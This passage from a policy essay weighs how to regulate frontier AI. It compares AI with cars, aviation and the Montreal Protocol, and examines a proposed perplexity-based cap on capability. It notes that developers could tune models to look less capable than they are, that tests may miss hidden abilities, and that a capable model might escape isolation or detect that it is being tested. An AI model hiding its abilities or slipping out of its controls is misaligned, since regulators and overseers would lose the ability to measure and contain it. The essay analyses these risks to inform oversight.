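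The pace of change makes AI models harder to approve. An airliner's design stays much the same for years after certification, so one long review can cover decades of flights. Developers update AI models every few months, and a new tool or a new way of connecting several copies can change what a model can do. An approval would therefore have to cover a range of changes, with a fresh review for anything outside it. Regulators would need to define clearly what counts as a significant change, or developers could present major changes as minor ones, as Boeing did with MCAS.

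Developing AI is more like running a nuclear plant or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses than like making cars, because the activity itself is hazardous before there is a product to sell. A car that never leaves the factory endangers few people. FRONTIER's emergency orders and the SAFE AI Act's tests would both cover developers' internal use of their AI systems.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can recall it within minutes, much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. But a government cannot recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied, so the theft of weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

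Foreign competitors also weaken the comparison with cars. The United States can require an imported car to meet its standards before anyone drives it on an American road, but it can't inspect a foreign model that someone runs abroad to attack an American hospital. Lehane expects open models from around the world to get closer to today's best systems, and argues for compatible international standards. The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent than car law because it limited ozone-destroying chemicals, such as CFCs, in many countries at once. But governments could find the factories that made CFCs, and the replacements were commercially attractive. A country that gave up a more capable AI model might have nothing comparable to replace it.

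These differences weaken the case for copying any one regulator, but they don't all favour less regulation. A developer that can cause harm before selling anything needs earlier oversight than a carmaker does. Foreign rivals make national rules less effective, but most of the strongest models still come from a few companies subject to American law.

### Can a single score limit what AI can do?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity (how well a model predicts text) as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

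A language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. Testers show it a text and record the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it gave to the words that actually came next. Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

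The measure takes little computing power to calculate, two testers who use the same model and text get the same result, and developers can track it during training. If the regulator specified the text and how to divide it into words, the measure would be objective in the sense that car-safety law requires.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could adjust a model so that it gives the right word a probability of 60% instead of 90%. That word would still be the model's first choice, but the model's perplexity on it would rise from 1.11 to 1.67, making the model look less capable.

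Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but his technical objections are sound. Volkswagen cheated by making its cars look cleaner than they were, whereas a limit on a model's abilities rewards its developer for making it look less capable than it is. That may be harder to detect. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but a failure might only mean that they asked in the wrong way.

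Perplexity could still be useful as one warning sign among several, alongside computing power, tests of dangerous skills and evidence of how much of a company's research is done by AI. Developers would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one. The SAFE AI Act leaves the choice of measure to CAISI, so the agency could replace a measure that developers had learned to game. But it would also have to decide what to measure, a question that OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet settled despite having far more staff and data.

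### Should transparency come first?

Some opponents of government-set standards accept that developers need oversight but think it is too early to say what safe development requires. They would start by making companies publish their plans, report incidents and let outsiders examine their models. According to Roll Call, the White House and some congressional Republicans favour voluntary standards and self-regulation. California's law is a stronger version of the approach because it makes the disclosures compulsory.

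The best reason to wait is that a bad standard can be hard to remove. Companies may design their models to pass it, auditors may learn to check only that, and regulators may spend their limited time on the wrong danger. An agency that had fixed a limit on computing power in 2023 would now be missing some of the most capable models. Incident reports and published risk assessments would give the agency better evidence for its next attempt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so other governments can learn from its mistakes.

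Supporters of standards can answer that early regulators did not wait for full knowledge either. The US government based many of its first car standards on specifications that engineers and government buyers already used. Congress set the 1970 exhaust limits before anyone knew how carmakers would meet them. Carmakers would have had much less reason to develop catalytic converters if Congress had only required them to publish their emissions.

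The exhaust limits are a good argument against waiting for a complete solution, but they only partly answer the objection. The government could measure whether a car met them, whereas regulators often can't measure whether a developer has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a law demanded a 90% cut in that risk, inspectors would have no way to test for compliance.

Governments can regulate some dangers without agreeing on how intelligent a model is. They could require developers to isolate hazardous tests, protect model weights, monitor what their agents do, keep a working way to shut them down and notify anyone whose systems they enter. Inspectors can check each of these directly, for example by checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet. The rules would need updating, and the simplest of them would not stop a sufficiently capable model from finding a way out.

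Rules on when a model is too dangerous to build or release will take longer to develop, and disclosure can help. But disclosure is weaker than inspection. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they were in a simulation, and if it had been required to publish its testing plans, they would probably have repeated the mistake. An inspector who checked the network connection might have found the error before the models did.
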